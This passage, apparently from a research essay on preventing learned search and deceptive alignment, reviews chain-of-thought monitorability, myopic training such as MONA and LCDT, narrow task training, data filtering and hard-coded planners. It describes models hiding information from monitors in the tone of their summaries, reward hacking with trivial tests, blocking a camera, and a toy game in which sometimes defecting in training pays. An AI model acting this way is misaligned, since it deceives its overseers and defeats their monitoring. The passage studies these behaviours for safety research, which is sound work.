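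According to TNW, Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". This suggests considerable hidden computation, but it doesn't show that the model compares options, since learned shortcuts could also produce the answers.

A model can also become more capable within a pass without becoming deeper. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers can train a model to compress several written steps into one pass, which leaves its NLS depth unchanged. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), models that predicted text better also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this reasoning. A depth limit that forces a current model to write out its reasoning on a task may therefore fail to force a later model of the same depth to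 do so. Designers would have to retest each new model without written reasoning and perhaps lower the limit.

### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

Even if the limit forces a long search into text, people must still be able to understand that text, and it may omit things that influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. They also found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that were unfaithful by Anthropic's criterion counted as faithful by other measures.

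These experiments are a limited test of the depth argument, because a model can use a hint with little serial computation and without writing about it. The argument applies to tasks that need more serial computation than one forward pass allows. It implies that the model must do some of the work on those tasks in its text, but not that the text will explain all of it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to chains of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. But in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Exame also describes, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only a record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show how often this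 happens.

Models may also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in leading models. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase this control, which it described as an imperfect proxy. It also expected monitoring to become harder as models grew more capable. The same month, the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relayed OpenAI's finding that chain-of-thought monitoring was less effective on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

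Training might reverse some of this decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. In December they reported that it made three models easier to monitor after they had deliberately made the models' reasoning less informative. Even so, the reasoning may not expose search, because text can predict an answer well without listing the alternatives the model considered or the criterion it used to choose among them.

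## Rewarding only short-term results

A myopic objective gives a model no credit for effects beyond the current step or episode. Unlike a limit on serial depth, which restricts how much a network can compute for any purpose, it changes only what earns reward. If training produces a mesa-optimizer, its search may then aim only at the near future. In that case, it would have no reason to behave well in training for the sake of a later payoff.

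### Three meanings of myopia

Researchers use "myopia" for three things. A training objective is myopic if it credits each action only with its immediate result. A model's goals are myopic if they concern only the current step. A model's reasoning is myopic if it leaves out later steps entirely.

A model trained on a myopic objective may still have long-term goals, because training evaluates only its behavior. It could score well at every step as a means to those goals, as in deceptive alignment. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger write that safety depends on how the model thinks, and that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic thinking. They add that nobody has worked out precisely what myopic thinking is.

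Rewarding only short-term results also does not guarantee short-term reasoning. Suppose a trainer rewards a chess program for each move according to a grandmaster's opinion of it, and never for winning. Even if the program optimizes only its reward for the current move, it may have to look many moves ahead to find one the grandmaster will like.

### Looking ahead to predict the next word

Training a language model to predict the next token rewards some foresight, although the objective sounds myopic. A researcher quoted in the forum discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of asking Claude what to call a person who studies the stars. Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" rather than "A", it has to predict that the next word will start with a vowel.

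Anthropic researchers found a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it wrote rhyming couplets (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In an example from Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the model's activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line. The researchers could steer the line to a different ending by suppressing the planned word and adding another, but only if they intervened at the line break.

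Other models plan less, or in ways that are harder to find. Of the models in *Where's the Plan?*, discussed earlier, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's early computation reveals about its later output. On text from a formal grammar, the early computation revealed mainly the next few tokens, but on a long path-finding task it also revealed much later ones.

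Ordinary next-token training is not strictly myopic in any case, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show. A transformer uses its hidden states from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. The training gradient is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

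The terms with $j>i$ change what the model computes at one token so that it can predict a later token better. Wu and colleagues call the resulting behaviour pre-caching, where the model computes something useless for the current token because it may help with later ones. Alternatively, whatever helps with the current token may also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two explanations, they trained comparison models without the $j>i$ terms.

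Their first test was an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$, it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must repeat $x_n$. The easiest method is to compute each sine as its number arrives, although the sine doesn't help with the output at that position. The table gives each model's loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

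| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned to pre-cache even when $p$ was 0.01, where any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero.

On natural text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In a second set of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. These models had already been through ordinary training, so the comparison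 is less clean. Neither experiment shows how much myopic training would worsen a current model's performance on long texts.

Removing these terms makes next-token training more myopic, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the resulting models may be easier to interpret. But training would still reward looking ahead when the current token depends on a later one, as "An" depends on the word that follows it.

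### Why a myopic model might still play along

A model's ability to look ahead is less worrying if the model cares only about the current step. A deceptively aligned model puts off pursuing its own goal and does what training rewards so that it can achieve more of that goal later. A model with myopic goals would have no reason to do this.

Xu and Hubinger examine this argument with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes 10 points from it in the next. Not pressing the button represents deception, because the agent gives up reward now for more later. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. They then describe several ways such an agent might decide not to.

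The agents in successive episodes reason alike, so one of them might treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. If both press, it gains 1 point and loses 10, which leaves it 9 points worse off than if neither had pressed. This kind of reasoning, called superrationality, could lead an agent to spare its successor even though it cares only about itself.

An agent may also be unsure which step it is in. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks it has already passed that step with probability $q$, the expected value of pressing is $1-10q$, so it should refrain once $q$ exceeds 10%. Similarly, a model that cannot tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because the possible benefit outweighs the downside.

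In a third case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The agent might press the second button, even though the first seems the obvious choice, because the earlier agent may be predicting what its successor will do in order to decide whether to let it exist. Deferring to its predecessor could then make the successor's own existence more likely.

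The remaining objection, which needs no unusual reasoning, is that an agent can pursue any goal myopically, including the goal of not pressing the button or of doing well under gradient descent. Every possible sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this will matter much in practice, because a goal like doing well under gradient descent seems more complicated than most training objectives and they see no gradual path by which training would reach it.

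The first three objections apply only to models that reason in these ways, and training might discourage such reasoning. One commenter on the post expects that, if similar situations come up in training, reinforcement learning that adjusts individual actions will teach reward-seeking agents to press the button. The commenter adds that selection among whole policies might instead teach them to cooperate across episodes.

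### A discount factor of zero

The simplest way to make reinforcement learning myopic is to change its discount factor, $\gamma$. Ordinary training favours the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\right],$$

where $r(s_i,a)$ is the immediate reward and $r_j$ is the reward at a later step $j$. With $\gamma = 0$, the sum disappears and only the immediate reward counts.

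Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this is enough. Their agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should defect anyway, and agents trained by a standard method with $\gamma = 0$ almost always did.

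The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Although each agent still learned with $\gamma = 0$, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate because the selection of agents had brought back the longer-term incentive.

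This happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time scale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responded to a correlation between an agent's consecutive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier cooperation. They found a similar effect in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with $\gamma = 0$ and no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, its estimates gave extra weight to the rewards of −0.5 for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row.

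Moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step reduced cooperation to near the normal level in most cases, because the benefit of cooperating went to the next agent to arrive. With only ten agents and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where a recommender can raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable. Population-based training had made the recommender accurate sooner, but it had also changed users' interests faster and further.

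Although these agents were far too simple to plan or to be mesa-optimizers with long-term goals, the experiments show that a training process can favour long-term effects even when its stated objective ignores them. A developer who sets $\gamma$ to zero and then chooses among trained models by their results over a month might restore the incentive in the same way. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that producing myopic models by rewarding myopic behaviour will be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and that designers will probably have to shape the model's internal mechanism instead.

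### An agent that ignores its influence on others

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes what such a mechanism might compute. LCDT stands for "Lonely" causal decision theory. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory predicts the consequences of each available action and takes the action with the best consequences. An LCDT agent first alters its model of the world by cutting the last link in every causal path from its own action to another agent's decision, and it counts its own later decisions as another agent's. It then predicts all of these decisions as if they depended on a fixed guess about what it will do now, whatever it actually does.

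One of the post's test problems is a simplified version of deceptive alignment. The agent passes through a series of training rounds and then deployment rounds, but cannot tell which round it is in. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and an overseer stops it. If it defects in deployment, it gets 4 points. Cooperating moves it to the next round, and cooperating in the last one gives it nothing. With one round of each kind, an agent that defects with probability $d$ expects

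$$d+4d(1-d)$$

points. Always defecting gives 1, while defecting five times in eight gives about 1.56, so the agent gains by sometimes behaving well in training. An LCDT agent believes that it cannot influence the overseer, and so expects its action in a training round to make no difference. It expects to gain from defecting in deployment. It therefore always defects, and the overseer catches it in training.

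The agent's belief that it cannot affect what people do also makes it much less useful. It would never ask a person to open a door, and if its reward depends on a person's judgement, it has no preference among its actions. The post therefore proposes using LCDT for agents that simulate people's reasoning and do not need to influence anyone.

LCDT also requires the model to identify which things are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which counts as an agent, the restriction does not apply and the model can deceive that person. LCDT does not rule out every long-term plan either. An LCDT agent might start building a factory, expecting its later self to continue, if no other agent's decision lies between its action and the result.

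One commenter on the post raised a further problem by imagining an LCDT agent that burns a kite while someone is flying it. The agent would have to predict that the person will keep steering a kite that no longer exists. A defender of LCDT accepted this false prediction because the agent would use the distorted model only to choose actions and could still learn from an accurate one. The commenter replied that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its later self will produce the same output regardless.

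LCDT specifies a kind of thinking that would rule out the simplest forms of deception, but the post gives no training method that reliably produces it. An LCDT agent still searches, since it compares actions and takes the one that scores best in its altered model.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a method that developers can train with. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets $\gamma$ to zero and adds a second reward. Training favours the action that maximizes

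$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can thus learn long-term strategies, but only those whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

The method targets exploits that take several steps, each of which brings little reward on its own. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

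In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, followed by code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. The models trained with MONA tried the exploit during training but did not learn it. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer so it had room to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

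In the second environment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Over five runs of each method, ordinary training led to better decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, while MONA came close to the best score possible without it. Both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

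The model trained in the ordinary way had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications but not the correct decisions, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment, since the model still hid nationality in the tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

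The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole, which increases its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The myopic agent pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but they could still find one at which it did not block the camera.

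These results support the claim that a short horizon can remove the incentive for a multi-step exploit. They do not show that the models had myopic goals, and the researchers did not test for learned search. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a model with a persistent character might pursue exploits that its training does not reward. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now. It could therefore learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, for example, it could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

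MONA does not prevent search. The programming model could consider thousands of possible test cases and submit the ones most likely to win approval. If the overseer approves only of steps that fit a good long-term plan, as the grandmaster does in the chess example, MONA may even reward the model for searching far into the future. MONA changes the aim of the search if training succeeds in giving the model the myopic goal.

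### What the approver has to foresee

The protection weakens if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the exploit came back despite the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues rank the sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

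| Source of approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | Excludes any plan that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes any plan whose value the overseer cannot see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that judgement | May predict a high reward without noticing that it comes from an exploit |
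| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, but it requires the approver to foresee the value of anything the model is to learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, move 37 of the second game, that top players took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who saw only the move would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have taught it. In Go, missing such a move has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, a move that baffles every expert could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

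A designer can recover some capability by letting the agent optimize over several steps and using approval to account for later effects. In the grid, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. MONA also does not prevent harm that an agent can do within one step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. For a very capable agent, that might be very small. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for most current systems and would try closer monitoring first. They would consider MONA more readily where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

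## Training on a narrow range of tasks

Unlike shortening the objective, restricting the training tasks is meant to make search less useful. In the toy model, it lowers $N$, the number of task instances. A network trained on only a few similar situations can store a good response to each instead of searching for one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested highly restricted training tasks as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

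A task can cover a narrow subject and still reward search. Chess and Sokoban are single games with simple rules, yet Hubinger and colleagues doubted that stored responses would be enough for chess, and the DRC network learned to plan by training only on Sokoban. How much a task rewards search depends on how many different solutions its training problems require, which a designer can't tell from the task's name.

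### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to a single general agent. He observes that AI systems come from research and development, a set of tasks that people can automate. Automating them would produce a large collection of services that together do whatever a general agent could do, including developing new services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he calls the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

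Hubinger and colleagues cite Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as a way to restrict tasks while staying competitive with a general system. But a service can be very broad. Sotala (2020), in a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superintelligent translation would count as a service, even though it requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. So would an agent trained by reinforcement learning on separate episodes, such as the DRC. CAIS limits what each system delivers, and a mesa-optimizer could stay within that limit.

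The service that develops other services is the hardest to keep narrow because it has to handle a new problem each time, and that kind of diversity favours search. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. One important difference is that many separate services now often use a single broadly trained model.

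### Science without people

STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger described in 2020, is a proposal to train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, to keep it from modelling people. Developers would use transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about other subjects.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect that avoiding tasks that require predicting people would reduce mesa-optimization. People often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts them has to reason about optimization, and it could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Predicting a person's choices might even require running something like human judgement, including motives.

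However, removing people from the data is hard. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model of humans may help with any data that humans produced, even if the task never mentions them. For example, people write physics articles, even though the articles aren't about people. Simulations, measurements and machine-generated proofs would be safer.

Training on mathematics also rewards search, even though the subject doesn't involve people, because finding a proof means choosing among many possible steps. STEM AI therefore seems more useful for preventing deception than for preventing search. A model that knows nothing about people or machine learning would have trouble understanding its own training well enough to be deceptively aligned.

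### From stored tasks to a general method

Experiments with small transformers show that the number of training tasks can change the kind of solution a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of up to 16 inputs and their outputs, to predict each output from the examples before it. The outputs were calculated from a hidden linear rule of eight numbers, with noise added. The researchers drew $M$ rules at random for training, then tested the model on new ones.

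They compared its predictions with two standard calculations. One assumes that the hidden rule must be among the $M$ training rules. It gives each stored rule $w_i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j)^2\right),$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the examples seen so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and then averages the rules using these weights. The other calculation, ridge regression, allows any rule, with large numbers less likely than small ones.

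To illustrate the difference, suppose each rule is a single number. The training rules are 0 and 1, the new rule is 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. For simplicity, every example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 2.

| Examples seen | Estimate from stored rules | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

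The first method cannot go beyond 1, the nearest rule it has stored. With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer performed much like this method, doing well on the training rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, training on more examples of each rule made the model rely more on those rules. Above it, more examples made the model better at new rules, even though relying on the stored ones would have given a lower training loss. A designer who wants a specialized model therefore has to limit the number of distinct tasks, because more examples of each task can make the model either more specialized or more general.

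Other design choices move the threshold. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 rules. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced performance. A developer who restricts the tasks could therefore partly undo the effect with an ordinary training setting.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found a similar change in image classification. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by applying random transformations to the images and shuffling the labels. When trained on few tasks, the model memorized them all and gained nothing from the labelled examples it saw before each prediction. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. A large enough model trained on at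 least 8,192 tasks learned from the examples even on unfamiliar tasks. After seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, a model trained only on digits classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time.

Kirsch and colleagues also report that how well a model learned from examples was limited more by its working memory than by its number of parameters. Restricting memory might therefore reinforce the effect of restricting tasks.

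Both experiments studied learned learning algorithms in small models, and neither tested whether the networks generate options and choose among them, so they are only indirect evidence about search. In the regression experiment, the method based on stored rules scores every candidate against the data, while ridge regression can calculate its answer directly from a formula. If the networks worked the way these methods do, the narrowly trained one would be closer to a search, the opposite of what the proposal intends. It is also unclear how to apply the thresholds to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues note, nobody has a good way to divide a large body of text into tasks.

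### Narrow data and the wrong goal

The main objection to narrow training is that it gives a network less information about which goal its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

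In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The reward had been correct, but going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level.

The levels were already diverse in other ways, because a program generated their layouts at random. The agents learned from that variety to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but it did not train them to pursue the coin rather than its location. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more randomization reduced it further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level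 was enough for agents to collect them anywhere.

Small variations in the training task do not always stop agents from relying on an unintended cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and an agent can learn to run to the right without searching. But the same ambiguity would affect a mesa-optimizer, as in the earlier example of the red doors. Narrowing the tasks may therefore make learned search rarer but make its objective worse when it does arise.

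The risk depends on which kind of variety the designer removes. Agents trained on only a few level layouts tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels. An agent is more dangerous when its training is varied enough to teach general skills but too uniform to identify the goal. A designer could keep the range of problems small while varying anything that accompanies the reward, such as the coin's position or the colour of a door. The two kinds of variety overlap, though, because once the coin can be anywhere, the agent has to find a route to it, which makes planning more useful.

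### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers usually train language models on text about almost every subject, so narrowing the training means filtering some of that text out. The best evidence on such filtering comes from attempts to remove hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter rejected documents containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier during the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

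The filtered models scored at about chance on questions where they could not compare the answer choices, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well.

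Other attempts have varied widely in success. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter at Anthropic that lowered a model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the lost third.

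In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

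None of this shows that filtering can remove search. Even with 8% of documents removed, the training data still contains an enormous variety of text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small subset of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Search is probably more like a general tendency, because a model could learn it from puzzles, programs, arguments or stories, and further training on any of these might restore it. Chen and colleagues suggest the more realistic goal of removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage. This might make a model less able to deceive its developers without making it search less.

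### Specialists built from general models

Most developers now make a specialized language system by adapting a broadly trained model. If that model learned to search during pretraining, narrowing its later training comes too late to prevent it. In the toy model, pretraining has already done the work of building the search, so applying that search to one more task takes almost no extra optimization. Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may hide the search without removing it.

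Training a specialist from scratch avoids this, but can be uncompetitive. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some only after days of computation. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Even AlphaProof was not a pure specialist, since it combined a pretrained language model with a search procedure, and its developers used a version of the general model Gemini to translate training problems into formal mathematics.

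Narrow systems probably still lead in 2026 in predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and playing chess and Go. Developers in these fields have large amounts of specialized data, or can generate it, and general text adds little. They can still choose the training data from the start. The strongest chess and Go programs still use hand-written search, so narrow training has not removed search from the whole system.

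### Choosing what to exclude and checking it

A designer who wants to discourage search should first consider how many distinct solutions the tasks require. To estimate whether that number is low enough, the designer could train several small models on increasingly large sets of tasks, as in the regression and image experiments, and test each on unseen tasks. A sharp improvement on the unseen tasks as the sets grow would suggest that the models have switched to a general method. The designer could stay below that threshold, but would need to repeat the test at full size because the threshold depends on model size and training settings.

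To remove a subject, the designer needs a filter that works on real documents. Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers on documents written by language models. The highest-scoring classifier took too much compute to run on every document, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. They had to train models on the filtered data to discover that these models knew slightly more about the hazardous subject than models trained without any filter.

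Tests of what a model knows can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice test of hazardous biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a test in which the model scored each answer separately. A designer should also try to restore the excluded ability by further training, and compare the result with a model trained on unfiltered data. To check for search itself, the designer needs the tests of activations and behaviour described earlier, because a low score on a subject doesn't show how the model reaches its answers.

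Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

The restriction also has to hold after release. If a narrow model can search the web or receives output from other services, its prompt may contain the excluded material. Unfamiliar inputs can also expose a wrong goal, as moving the coin did, so a bounded service needs a way to reject inputs unlike those it was trained on.

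## Putting the search in an external planner

Programmers can write the search by hand instead of leaving it to training, as they do in the strongest chess and Go programs. The trained network then supplies only what the search needs, such as moves to consider, predictions of their results, or estimates of how good a position is. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization. They suggest that a network has less to gain from searching internally if it is paired with a strong planner. A planner also tends to make a system more capable, so developers often have another reason to use one.

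A planner may also make the objective easier to control. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards an agent when the lamp is on. An agent whose objective is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose objective is to have the lamp on, so training based only on behaviour cannot distinguish them. But a network trained to predict the reward must learn that it comes when the lamp is on, not when the button is pressed, so a planner that uses this prediction would aim to have the lamp on.

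### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations. It does so in a series of simulations, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into four phases:

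1. **Selection:** starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion:** it adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation:** the network estimates the position's value and gives probabilities for the moves that could follow.
4. **Backup:** the program uses the value to update the average for every move on the path to that position.

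The most promising move $a$ in position $s$ is the one with the highest total $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and $U$ is a bonus for exploration:

$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The table shows an invented example with $c=1$ after 16 simulations.

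| Move | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus $U$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose it finds a strong reply by the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at −0.9. B's average drops to 0.10 and its total to 0.28, so the following simulation tries A. After the last simulation, the program chooses among the moves by the number of visits each one received.

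AlphaZero's training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

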